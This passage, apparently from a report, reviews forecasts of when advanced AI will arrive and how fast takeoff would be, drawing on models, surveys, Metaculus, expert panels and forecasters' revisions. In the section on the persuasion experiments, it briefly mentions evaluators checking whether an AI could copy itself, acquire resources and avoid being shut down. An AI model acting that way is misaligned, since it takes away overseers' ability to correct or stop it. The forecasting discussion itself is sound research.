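Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that a hundredfold speed-up in coding would make research only five times faster, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. The later steps are very uncertain. For the last one, their 80% interval for how long humans alone would take runs from 2.4 years to a million, and even at 2,000 times the human pace, a million years of work would take five centuries. Their interval for the arrival of superintelligence therefore runs from June 2027 to after 2100, although people usually quote the median of about one year.

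The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model replaced this forecast and moved the dates later. It divides the path into automating coding, automating research taste, and the period after AI has made human researchers obsolete. In the model's last period, improvements in research taste alone could make progress accelerate. Whether they would depends on how much more a top researcher gets from each experiment than a median one, how quickly AI's taste improves with effective compute, and how quickly ideas become harder to find.

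With Lifland's median settings, if only AI's research taste improves, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes 20% longer than the last. The doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as fast as in the *AI 2027* forecast. Unlike that forecast, the model includes growth in computing power during takeoff, so AI can still reach superintelligence when the feedback loop in software research weakens.

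The model also links early arrival with fast takeoff. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% are more aggressive than the *AI 2027* forecast, about twice the share among all simulations. Kokotajlo wasn't sure this link was right, since a later AI might have far more computing power available to it.

The four models draw on different mixtures of data and judgment:

| Model | Inputs with measurements behind them | Inputs that are mainly judgment |
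|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency | Computation that AGI requires; gap between automating 20% and 100% of tasks |
| Davidson and Houlden | Past trends in software efficiency, used for r | Initial speed-up; distance to the limits of software |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Surveys of researchers about hypothetical speed-ups | Human-only times; final choice of speed-ups |
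| AI Futures Project | Time-horizon trend; how quickly AI has passed through the human range on various tests | Time horizon of an Automated Coder; how research skill translates into general ability |

Most measurements cover the period before full automation. For what happens afterwards, forecasters have to extrapolate human research trends to AI researchers or guess. Lifland gives a 60% chance of superintelligence within three years of an Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project's model gave 43%, and Lifland used judgment to raise the figure, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and the wider economy. This 17-point adjustment is larger than many updates forecasters make in response to new evidence.

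### Too much detail for the evidence

In the online discussion of Davidson and Houlden's paper, a critic complained that its model was far more detailed than anyone's knowledge of its inputs. The main example was how far software could improve before reaching its limits. Davidson and Houlden guessed that fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm might make it 3 to 30 times more efficient, and the critic asked why the figure couldn't be 300 or three million. Half of the inputs to the estimate of the initial speed-up were guesses from five laboratory employees. The critic worried that readers would see a long paper with simulations and economic equations and assume its evidence was equally substantial.

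Davidson replied that the model was only four lines of code. The paper was long because it examined each input from several angles, and estimating them less carefully wouldn't have made the forecast better. Running many simulations showed what the guesses implied and let other people substitute their own. Davidson also pointed out that the paper rounded its results and warned readers not to trust the exact numbers. An earlier draft had more warnings, but reviewers found them excessive.

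Davidson largely agreed with the critic about the limits of software. The paper put those limits at 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond the human brain, a range based on multiplying together interviewees' guesses about possible improvements. The high guesses multiplied to 12 orders of magnitude, which Davidson and Houlden reduced to 10 in case they had counted some gains twice. Davidson accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider and that a wider range would make very large explosions more likely. Davidson also removed "exactly" from a description of the paper as forecasting how big the explosion would be.

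The disputed input affects the paper's 20% figure much more than its 60% figure. Davidson equates ten years of recent progress with about ten factors of ten in efficiency. Three years of progress would then need about three factors of ten, which is below even the low end of the disputed range, so raising the top of the range would hardly affect the 60% figure. That figure depends mainly on r and the initial speed-up. Ten years of progress would need about as much improvement as the top of the range allows, so the 20% figure depends heavily on where the top is set, which is a guess.

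Another commenter argued that a calculation is only as accurate as its worst input, so an intuitive guess would be better than a sophisticated model with poor inputs. This is too sweeping, because an intuitive guess about takeoff depends on the same inputs without stating them. The argument would be a good reason to distrust a forecast that reported only a median.

### Evidence that would change the estimates

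Laboratories could narrow the range for r by publishing how quickly their algorithmic efficiency has grown since 2024 and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI for research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on spending to run AI for research. That figure matters more each year, because software progress can accelerate without r being high. Suppose efficiency gains rise from threefold to tenfold a year. If research effort is still growing 2.5-fold a year, the estimate of r rises from 1.2 to 2.5, but if AI labour has raised growth in total effort to sevenfold a year, r is still about 1.2.

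A record of which small experiments correctly predicted the behaviour of large models would help estimate σ. If small experiments become less predictive as the largest models grow, laboratories will need ever larger experiments, which favours the low estimate of σ. Laboratories could also compare teams that received much more AI labour with teams that received more chips.

Such a comparison is more informative when the increase in labour is larger. In the worked example, doubling labour raises research effort by 33% if σ is ½ and by 46% if it is 2, a difference that ordinary measurement error could easily hide. With ten times the labour and the same chips, the predicted increases are 80% and 330%. If a team in that position tripled its research output, and a forecaster thought this had a 60% chance if labour and chips are substitutes and a 10% chance if they are complements, the likelihood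 ratio would be 6. A forecaster who began with even odds would then give an 86% chance that labour can substitute for chips.

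## How expert and community estimates have moved

Few people calculate their date for advanced AI from a growth equation. Most published estimates come from surveys, forecasting sites and expert panels, where people can reach an answer however they like. If the organisers repeat a question over several years, the answers show how opinion has moved, but rarely why.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In an early survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by about 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, using nearly identical questions each time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third round and defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as unaided machines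 that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone deploys them.

The 2022 survey had 738 respondents from two leading machine-learning conferences. For 2023, Grace and colleagues wrote to people who had published in any of six venues, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part. Respondents asked about dates gave three pairs, each a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, then averaged the curves.

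| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with an even chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Chance of explosive technological progress within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that AI is vastly better than people within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that the intelligence explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |

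The forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier in the next fourteen months. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in those months is the obvious explanation, but nobody asked the respondents why their views had changed. Most of the 2023 respondents can't have answered in 2022, since the new sample was almost four times as large. Grace and colleagues found no sign that recruiting from four more venues had made much difference to the forecasts. Dates also moved earlier under the question format that tends to produce late ones.

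Researchers revised their nearer forecasts much less. Thirty-two tasks appeared in both surveys. Their forecast dates moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. The forecast year for a 10% chance of HLMI moved from 2029 to 2027. The most distant date, for machines that could take over every occupation, moved the most, from 2164 to 2116.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of people who had also responded in 2016. Their date for a 50% chance of HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076. Although the 2016 and 2022 surveys gave nearly the same date, estimates may therefore have moved later and then back again between them.

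Views on takeoff barely moved. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that most respondents in 2016 thought explosive progress soon after HLMI was "possible but improbable", and the median answers in 2023 were almost the same. The argument in the table's last row is that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The medians might miss a moderate shift, because people tend to give round numbers and the answers to that question came in broad bands. Only about 300 people answered each of the takeoff questions in 2023.

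The typical answer about takeoff speed was the same in the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but the surveys imply that an early, fast takeoff has become more likely because respondents expect HLMI sooner. If the 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of HLMI applies whenever HLMI arrives, the chance that both HLMI and explosive progress have happened reaches 10% in 2062 under the 2022 survey's forecasts and in 2049 under the 2023 survey's.

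### Metaculus

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast, the dates have moved further and in both directions. The easier of its two best-known questions about general AI requires a single system to do things a typical college graduate can do, such as solving maths problems from a US college entrance exam and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the community's date was 2050 in early 2020, later October 2042, and about a year after that January 2026. By October 2025 it had slipped to August 2027.

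The harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), also requires the system to have physical skills, such as assembling a model car. In February 2025 the Metaculus community's median was April 2030, with half of the probability between October 2026 and April 2038. By October the median was October 2033. Longterm Wiki's copy of the page, stored in March 2026, gives a median of September 2032.

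Over eight months of 2025, the date for the harder question moved three and a half years later, even though AI was improving quickly. That is reasonable if forecasters had expected even faster progress. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, explained a similar change of mind that August in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have produced models that could succeed at eight-hour tasks half the time. According to the post, time horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024. Progress had sped up but fallen short of the very fast scenario, so AGI before 2029 now seemed substantially less likely.

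The Metaculus median can also move without anyone changing their mind, when new forecasters join. The harder question had about 1,500 forecasters in February 2025 and 1,800 in October.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

Surveying the same panel each time avoids that problem. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its members include AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting world events. A sample of the public also answers the surveys. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

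*Introducing LEAP* originally summarised one early result as a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI that outdoes any software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. A reader noticed that panellists had instead estimated what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose that scenario as the closest match to reality. Someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose it gives the same answer as someone who sees a 23% chance that everyone will. The institute corrected its report. The question was also about how capable AI will be by a certain date, so even a true probability would have been a timeline forecast, not an estimate of takeoff speed.

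By spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute had surveyed its panel eight times. The eighth survey, covered in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), repeated a question from the first about how important AI will be by 2040. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people's answers changed little, with about 74% staying within one level of their first answer, 15% rising by more than one level and 11% falling by more than one.

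The panel also gave dates for AGI, though there is no earlier round to compare them with. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms a strong professional at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

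The experts gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065, in both cases assuming it happens before 2100. They also gave a 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. With that included, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. This is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the experts' unconditional median would be about 2057. The 2023 survey of AI researchers gave 2047, but the difference doesn't show that experts have become more cautious, because the two groups are different and HLMI, the milestone in the older survey, includes physical work.

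People who follow AI forecasting closely give much earlier dates. In a 2025 survey described in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median forecast for AI that beats people at every cognitive task was 2030.

### Two attempts at persuasion

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether good arguments change people's forecasts, which none of these series can show. Over several months, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast threats to humanity. They worked alone, then debated in teams, wrote up their reasoning and read other teams' arguments. Prizes rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. By the end, the median superforecaster still gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%.

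In 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group of people who disagreed more sharply. For eight weeks, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, read and discussed each other's arguments. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Under Bayes' rule, these changes correspond to likelihood ratios of about 0.75 for the worried group and 1.2 for the sceptics. The two groups' odds still differed by a factor of about 200.

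The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring them closer together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the group expected the answer to close about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

These experiments measured beliefs about catastrophe, so they are only indirect evidence about timelines. In the second, both sides gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically important cognitive work by 2100. Much of their disagreement was about what would happen afterwards and how quickly.

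### What would change forecasts of takeoff

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, dealt with takeoff more directly. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that progress would triple in speed, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. They then estimated it again, assuming that AI had reached certain levels of research ability.

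| Assumption | Experts, median | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

The gap shrank from 12 points to 2.5 when forecasters assumed success on month-long projects. If we treat each median as one person's forecast, the likelihood ratio was about 2.5 for superforecasters and 1.03 for experts, so such success would be almost no evidence to the experts. Individual forecasts may have changed more than the medians, since the median forecaster can be a different person each time.

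Both groups thought they would learn little if AI beat people on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day. Many already expected this by 2027. They would therefore learn more about takeoff from results on long, open-ended projects than from another record on a familiar benchmark. Most of the experts' medians for faster progress exceeded 50% only if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, and some superforecasters doubted that even this would be enough.

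Superforecasters and experts didn't converge on how faster progress would affect the world. For extreme events such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year, the superforecasters' median probabilities were all below 0.5% and the experts' were all above 18%. A large gap remained even when both groups assumed a tenfold acceleration. Most experts took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were divided. There were 18 participants, so replacing a few could have changed the medians considerably.

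### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project has explained its forecast changes in unusual detail. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) goes back to 2018, when Kokotajlo's forecasts implied a median of roughly 2070 for AGI. His median fell to 2050 by early 2020, 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. In February 2025 he moved it later, to 2028, mainly because of an argument developed by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic. They estimated when AI would master a set of research benchmarks, and then how long it would take to close the gaps between those benchmarks and real work.

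Lifland's median forecast for AGI was 2060 in 2021 and moved to 2050 the next year, after AI did much better than expected on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. By January 2024 it was 2038. Lifland no longer remembers exactly why, but thinks GPT-4 and Cotra's revised forecast probably contributed. Lifland later moved the median to 2035, partly because of time spent with people who expected AGI sooner.

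The team's best-known revision came in December 2025, when its new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*. With Lifland's median settings, the old model gave January 2027 if each doubling of the time horizon was easier than the last, and September 2028 if it wasn't. The new one gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project divided the five-year difference as follows:

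| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |

Part of the first change corrected mistakes in the old model, which had accidentally assumed that software improvements don't get harder to find and had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help along the way. Only 0.6 years of the total came from slower measured growth than expected in the length of tasks that AI could do with 80% reliability. Some of the other changes also used data, but the team attributed more of its revision to better modelling than to new evidence.

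Newspapers misreported the change as a retreat from a confident prediction of AGI in 2027. They had compared 2027, the team's single most likely year, with medians from the new forecasts. In a distribution with a long tail of late dates, the median comes well after the most likely year, so this comparison shows a delay even if nobody has changed their forecast. Lifland had also never fully trusted the old model. In April 2025, one version of it gave a date of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland's own median was 2030.

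Lifland's view of takeoff also changed. In April 2025, Lifland's median for AGI was one year after the median for a superhuman coder. By January 2026, it was about two and a half years after the median for an Automated Coder (AC), which is a slightly easier milestone. That explains some of the difference, but the new model also predicted a slower takeoff.

The next two revisions brought the dates forward again:

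| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an AC | Lifland's median for an AC |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The main reason for the April update was faster progress in coding than expected. New models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had stayed on the steeper time-horizon trend, and METR's updated task set made it look steeper still. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an AC would need, from three years to one. The AI Futures Project gave some weight to rapid revenue growth from coding agents, and a little to the views of researchers at AI companies who still expected automated research sooner than the team did.

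A simple extrapolation shows how these changes compare. AI could then do tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. Taking a working year as 2,000 hours, a three-year horizon is 12 doublings away, which takes 66 months at the old rate and 48 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year removes 1.6 doublings, or about six more months. The faster trend therefore accounts for three quarters of the change here, and Kokotajlo's lower requirement for an AC accounts for the rest. The team's model includes other effects, and its date moved less than in this calculation.

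In April, the medians for TED-AI, AI that matches the best human experts, also moved about a year and a half earlier. Since the AC medians moved by a similar amount, the team's expected takeoff speed hardly changed.

In August, Lifland and colleagues added two ways of estimating when an AC would arrive, one using AI companies' revenue and the other using coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In the simplest version of the second method, uplift minus one grows exponentially. If u is today's uplift, U the uplift that an AC provides and d the doubling time, the wait is

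d × log₂[(U − 1)/(u − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5 months, which put the date 21 months away, in May 2028. The least certain of these numbers is u, today's uplift. A METR study had found values as low as 1.04, though METR thought its results were too low, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. With the same U and d, an uplift of 1.04 gives a date of spring 2030, and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

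All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is limited evidence because the same people chose the inputs for each method. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they might have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. They also stated explicitly that their forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown. Some of them had already assumed this, although the published explanation implied otherwise. They didn't estimate how much of the move to earlier dates came from settling on one definition.

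The same update also made their model's predicted takeoff slower. The model now included the time needed to train a new model before a company can benefit from better algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. A forthcoming test of research taste pointed toward a faster takeoff, and Lifland raised the estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, added a 25% chance that unforeseen bottlenecks would make the step from AC to TED-AI last at least six months.

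### How much came from argument, data and definitions

The December 2025 revision is the best evidence that arguments move forecasts, because measured progress falling short of expectations explains only about an eighth of the five-year shift. Lifland and colleagues found specific problems in their own model, including a bug and a failure to account for diminishing returns, and could calculate how much each correction moved the date. Participants in the persuasion experiments argued over broader questions and mostly kept their opinions.

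More of the movement in 2026 came from data. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), the podcast host Rob Wiblin went through the evidence up to July and brought his timelines forward by about a year. Useful AI agents had arrived roughly a year earlier than he expected, revenue had grown faster, and Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research. METR's time-horizon trend continued at the pace he had assumed, so it didn't change his forecast. AI still struggled with messy real-world tasks, which pointed towards later dates.

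Part of Wiblin's update reversed an earlier one. In January he had argued that AI was improving largely by thinking for longer, which would soon make it too expensive. A later analysis of METR's tasks found that successful AI work cost about 3% as much as human work, even as the tasks got longer. This evidence made his forecast dates earlier mainly by correcting a previous update that had delayed them too much.

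A changed definition is unlikely to have caused the thirteen-year jump in the AI Impacts surveys, because the question about HLMI stayed essentially the same. New AI systems are the most plausible cause, but the surveys don't show how much of the jump came from what researchers learned from those systems and how much came from the public excitement around them. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that many forecasters had expected slower progress than occurred, so some movement towards earlier dates was justified.

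Definitions matter most when comparing forecasts from different sources. Between 2022 and 2026, none of these groups moved its forecast for a fixed milestone by as much as the 69 years that separate the AI Impacts survey's two dates.

Forecasters have had much less data on takeoff speed. The AI Futures Project changed its estimates mainly because it modelled research taste differently in December and added training time in August. The researchers in the AI Impacts surveys gave nearly the same answers throughout.

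## Biases in beliefs about AI timelines and takeoff

Two people with the same beliefs about AI can give dates decades apart if they hear the question in different words. Grace and colleagues measured this in the AI Impacts surveys by asking about nearly the same event in more than one way. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation by the time they can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Yet the forecast date for all occupations was 75 years later than the date for all tasks in the 2016 survey, 104 years later in 2022 and 69 years later in 2023.

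Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but the questions differed in several ways. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case first may have pushed their dates later. In 2023, the most common category of "last" jobs was computer and mathematical work, where AI has since advanced very quickly. Some respondents may also have thought of physical labour only when they read "occupation", or allowed time for employers to adopt the machines, although the question was only about feasibility.

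The answer format also affects forecasts. Half of the respondents named the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the milestone about tasks, would exist. The other half gave the probability that it would exist by certain years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. In 2023 the first group's answers put an even chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. The published figure of 24 years combines them. The 17-year gap between formats was larger than the 13-year change in the combined date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were fourteen months apart. Asking for probabilities produced later dates in all three surveys, and nobody knows which format is more accurate.

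Estimates of very small probabilities are even more sensitive to how the question is asked. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* describes a 2023 survey that asked college graduates about human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when respondents gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they gave odds after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Grace and colleagues say a similar effect might apply to AI researchers to some extent, though the researchers' expertise and quantitative training might reduce it.

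Averaging thousands of survey answers doesn't remove an error that the question's wording causes in all of them. But if the wording stays the same, repeated surveys can still show how opinion moves, so wording effects are a reason to distrust the forecast date much more than the change between surveys.

### Who ends up forecasting

People who expect powerful AI soon have more reason to work on it and to publish forecasts about it, so published forecasts should give earlier dates than equally informed people would give on average. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, writes that many people in AI safety and the communities around it have "coalesced" around three expectations: AI will soon improve itself, superintelligence will follow quickly, and the world will change radically soon after that. Someone who asked around in these communities would find wide agreement,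 but couldn't tell how much of it came from the evidence and how much came from the kind of people who had joined.

Selection into a survey is easier to check than selection into a field. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods argues that the 15% response rate in 2023 did little to bias the results. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", about 95% of people who answered one question finished the survey, and only 10% reported a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

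One difference in response rates even pushed the dates later. Researchers who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as researchers overall, and they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 11 years earlier than the other respondents. If they made up half of the researchers contacted, they would be 42% of the respondents, and correcting for the missing eight percentage points would make the average date about 0.9 years earlier.

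A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* made a similar estimate of the likely size of response bias. Response rates differed between groups, such as academics and people in industry, by at most a factor of about 1.5, and the commenter doubted that opinions about AI would affect response rates more than that. If people who expect AI within twenty years were 1.5 times as likely to respond and made up 40% of respondents, they would be about 31% of the researchers contacted. That would move a median, but not by enough to explain the much larger gaps between surveys of different groups.

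This evidence doesn't account for people who never became AI researchers because they expected the field to make little progress. Their absence would make the forecast dates earlier, and surveying people who publish at AI conferences can't reveal this effect.

A selected group isn't necessarily less accurate, and a forecaster who ignored everyone in the AI community would be replacing one bias with another. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The second group predicted the year's progress slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Outsiders have also made large errors. According to Williams, superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved that score in July 2025.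 In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming benchmark to be 14% in 2026 and 33% in 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's set of problems.

We can infer little about takeoff from these results, because people can agree about next year's benchmarks and still disagree about what happens after AI takes over research. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Guests who disagreed about whether AI threatens human existence differed over forecasts and over what would cause what, but rarely over current facts.

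Valentine (2026), in *Cold Takes*, complains that people on forums such as LessWrong stay quiet when they have nothing unusual to add, so members post a far wider range of views than they find plausible. This makes the published range a poor guide to how uncertain people are, though it doesn't push the average date in any particular direction.

### Predicting AI within one's own lifetime

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested a popular explanation for early dates, that people predict AI for late in their own lives because they hope to live to see it. They found no sign of this tendency, sometimes called the Maes–Garreau law, in 95 dated predictions going back to 1950. Older people did not predict AI sooner than younger people, and the predicted dates did not cluster around the time when each forecaster could expect to die.

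More than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. That may be why the law seemed plausible. If a 40-year-old predicts AI in 20 years, the date falls within a normal lifetime even if hope didn't influence the prediction.

AI Impacts later reanalyzed the same data and also concluded that the lifetime law probably doesn't hold. But it found a mistake behind another well-known result in the paper, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had treated a spreadsheet column about how people justified their predictions as a record of who was an expert. People still cite the paper as proof that expertise is worthless in this field, though the data never showed that.

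Predictions that AI is about twenty years away are also less universal than the collection suggests, because the collection consists of statements that people chose to make in public. When AI Impacts surveyed researchers, they put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 45 years away in 2016, 37 years away in 2022 and 24 years away in 2023. Only the 2023 forecast is in the usual range, and it followed a year of rapid progress.

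### Deference and double counting

Most people don't have time to build their own forecast, so they borrow one from people they trust. A participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* admits that their median time to superintelligence depends on whom they have talked to recently. It is decades after conversations with some colleagues, and under ten years after conversations with Kokotajlo and another colleague.

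Adopting someone else's forecast is sensible if they know more, but it is a mistake to count the borrowed forecast as a second piece of evidence. Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance that an Automated Coder arrives before some date, and then sees five forecasters predict that it will. The reader thinks each forecaster is twice as likely to make this prediction if it is right as if it is wrong. If all five worked independently, the combined likelihood ratio is 2^5 = 32, and the reader's probability should rise to 89%. If four of them adopted the first one's view, the ratio is 2 and the probability should rise to only 33%.

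Most cases fall between these extremes. If n forecasts are equally uncertain and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts.

| Correlation between errors | 5 forecasters | 20 forecasters | 100 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

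If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of 0.5, the average of a hundred forecasts is about as informative as the average of two independent ones. Adding more people from the same circle provides almost no new information, while a single forecaster who reasons separately provides about half as much as the whole group.

The best-known forecasts of November 2026 were not independent. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interpreted METR's assessment of Anthropic a day after it came out, with modelling help from Greenblatt and comments from Kokotajlo and Lifland. Four days later, Lifland and colleagues brought their dates forward because of the same assessment. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, recalls first writing an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, using Greenblatt's model and one of the figures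 Cotra used. Mowshowitz lists others who reconsidered their timelines in response, including Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

All of them may have been right to react, and several examined the argument for themselves. A person who checks a calculation and could have rejected it provides some evidence that it is sound, and better evidence than a person who repeats someone's date. But the assessment itself should count once, no matter how many people cite it. Deference spreads the views of the most trusted forecasters, whether they favour early or late dates, and makes everyone look more certain than they should be.

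### Detailed scenarios

The conjunction effect is the tendency to find a story more convincing as it gains detail, although every added detail makes it less likely to be true. In a 1982 experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group's estimate was about three times as high, even though its event was a special case of the first group's.

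The scenario *AI 2027* describes AI's development month by month, and this detail may lead readers to overestimate how likely it is. If a story has ten important steps and each has a 90% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole story has about a 35% chance. A reader who finds each step plausible may think the outcome is close to certain. Since the scenario has a fast takeoff, this error would bias forecasts towards early dates and fast takeoffs.

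Sceptics can misuse the same arithmetic. If a critic divides the path to superintelligence into ten steps and multiplies their probabilities, the result will look tiny, but it applies only to that exact sequence, and many others could lead to the same outcome. The steps may also depend on one another, since an AI good enough to pass the first few probably has a better chance at the rest.

When Kokotajlo's team introduced *AI 2027*, they called themselves "highly uncertain" and hoped only that the story would "rhyme with reality". The case for writing it anyway is that detail makes a forecast checkable. Williams notes that a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, about the years up to 2026, has held up surprisingly well, which would mean little if it had predicted only that AI would become important.

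People have used *AI 2027* in the same way. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by as much as the scenario forecasts for five months later. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the scenario with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of real research tasks that AI completes with 80% reliability, and found the scenario's task lengths 111 and 114 times too long. A critic published a competing forecast, *My AI Predictions for 2027*, which predicts that AI still won't be improving itself in any meaningful way by the end of that year. AI progress can be ahead of the scenario on one measure and far behind it on another, and readers can tell only because the scenario gives numbers.

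### Self-reported speed-ups

In 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

The programmers thought they had worked 1.25 times as fast with AI, but they had actually worked 0.84 times as fast. This kind of error matters a great deal for the uplift method that Lifland and colleagues added in August 2026, in which the waiting time for an Automated Coder depends on today's uplift minus one. The method gives a date if the uplift is 1.25 but no date if it is below 1. The effect is milder when AI is clearly useful. If staff report an uplift of 3 and the true uplift is 2, uplift minus one is twice as high as it should be, so the forecast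 date is too early by one doubling time, or five months with Kokotajlo's settings.

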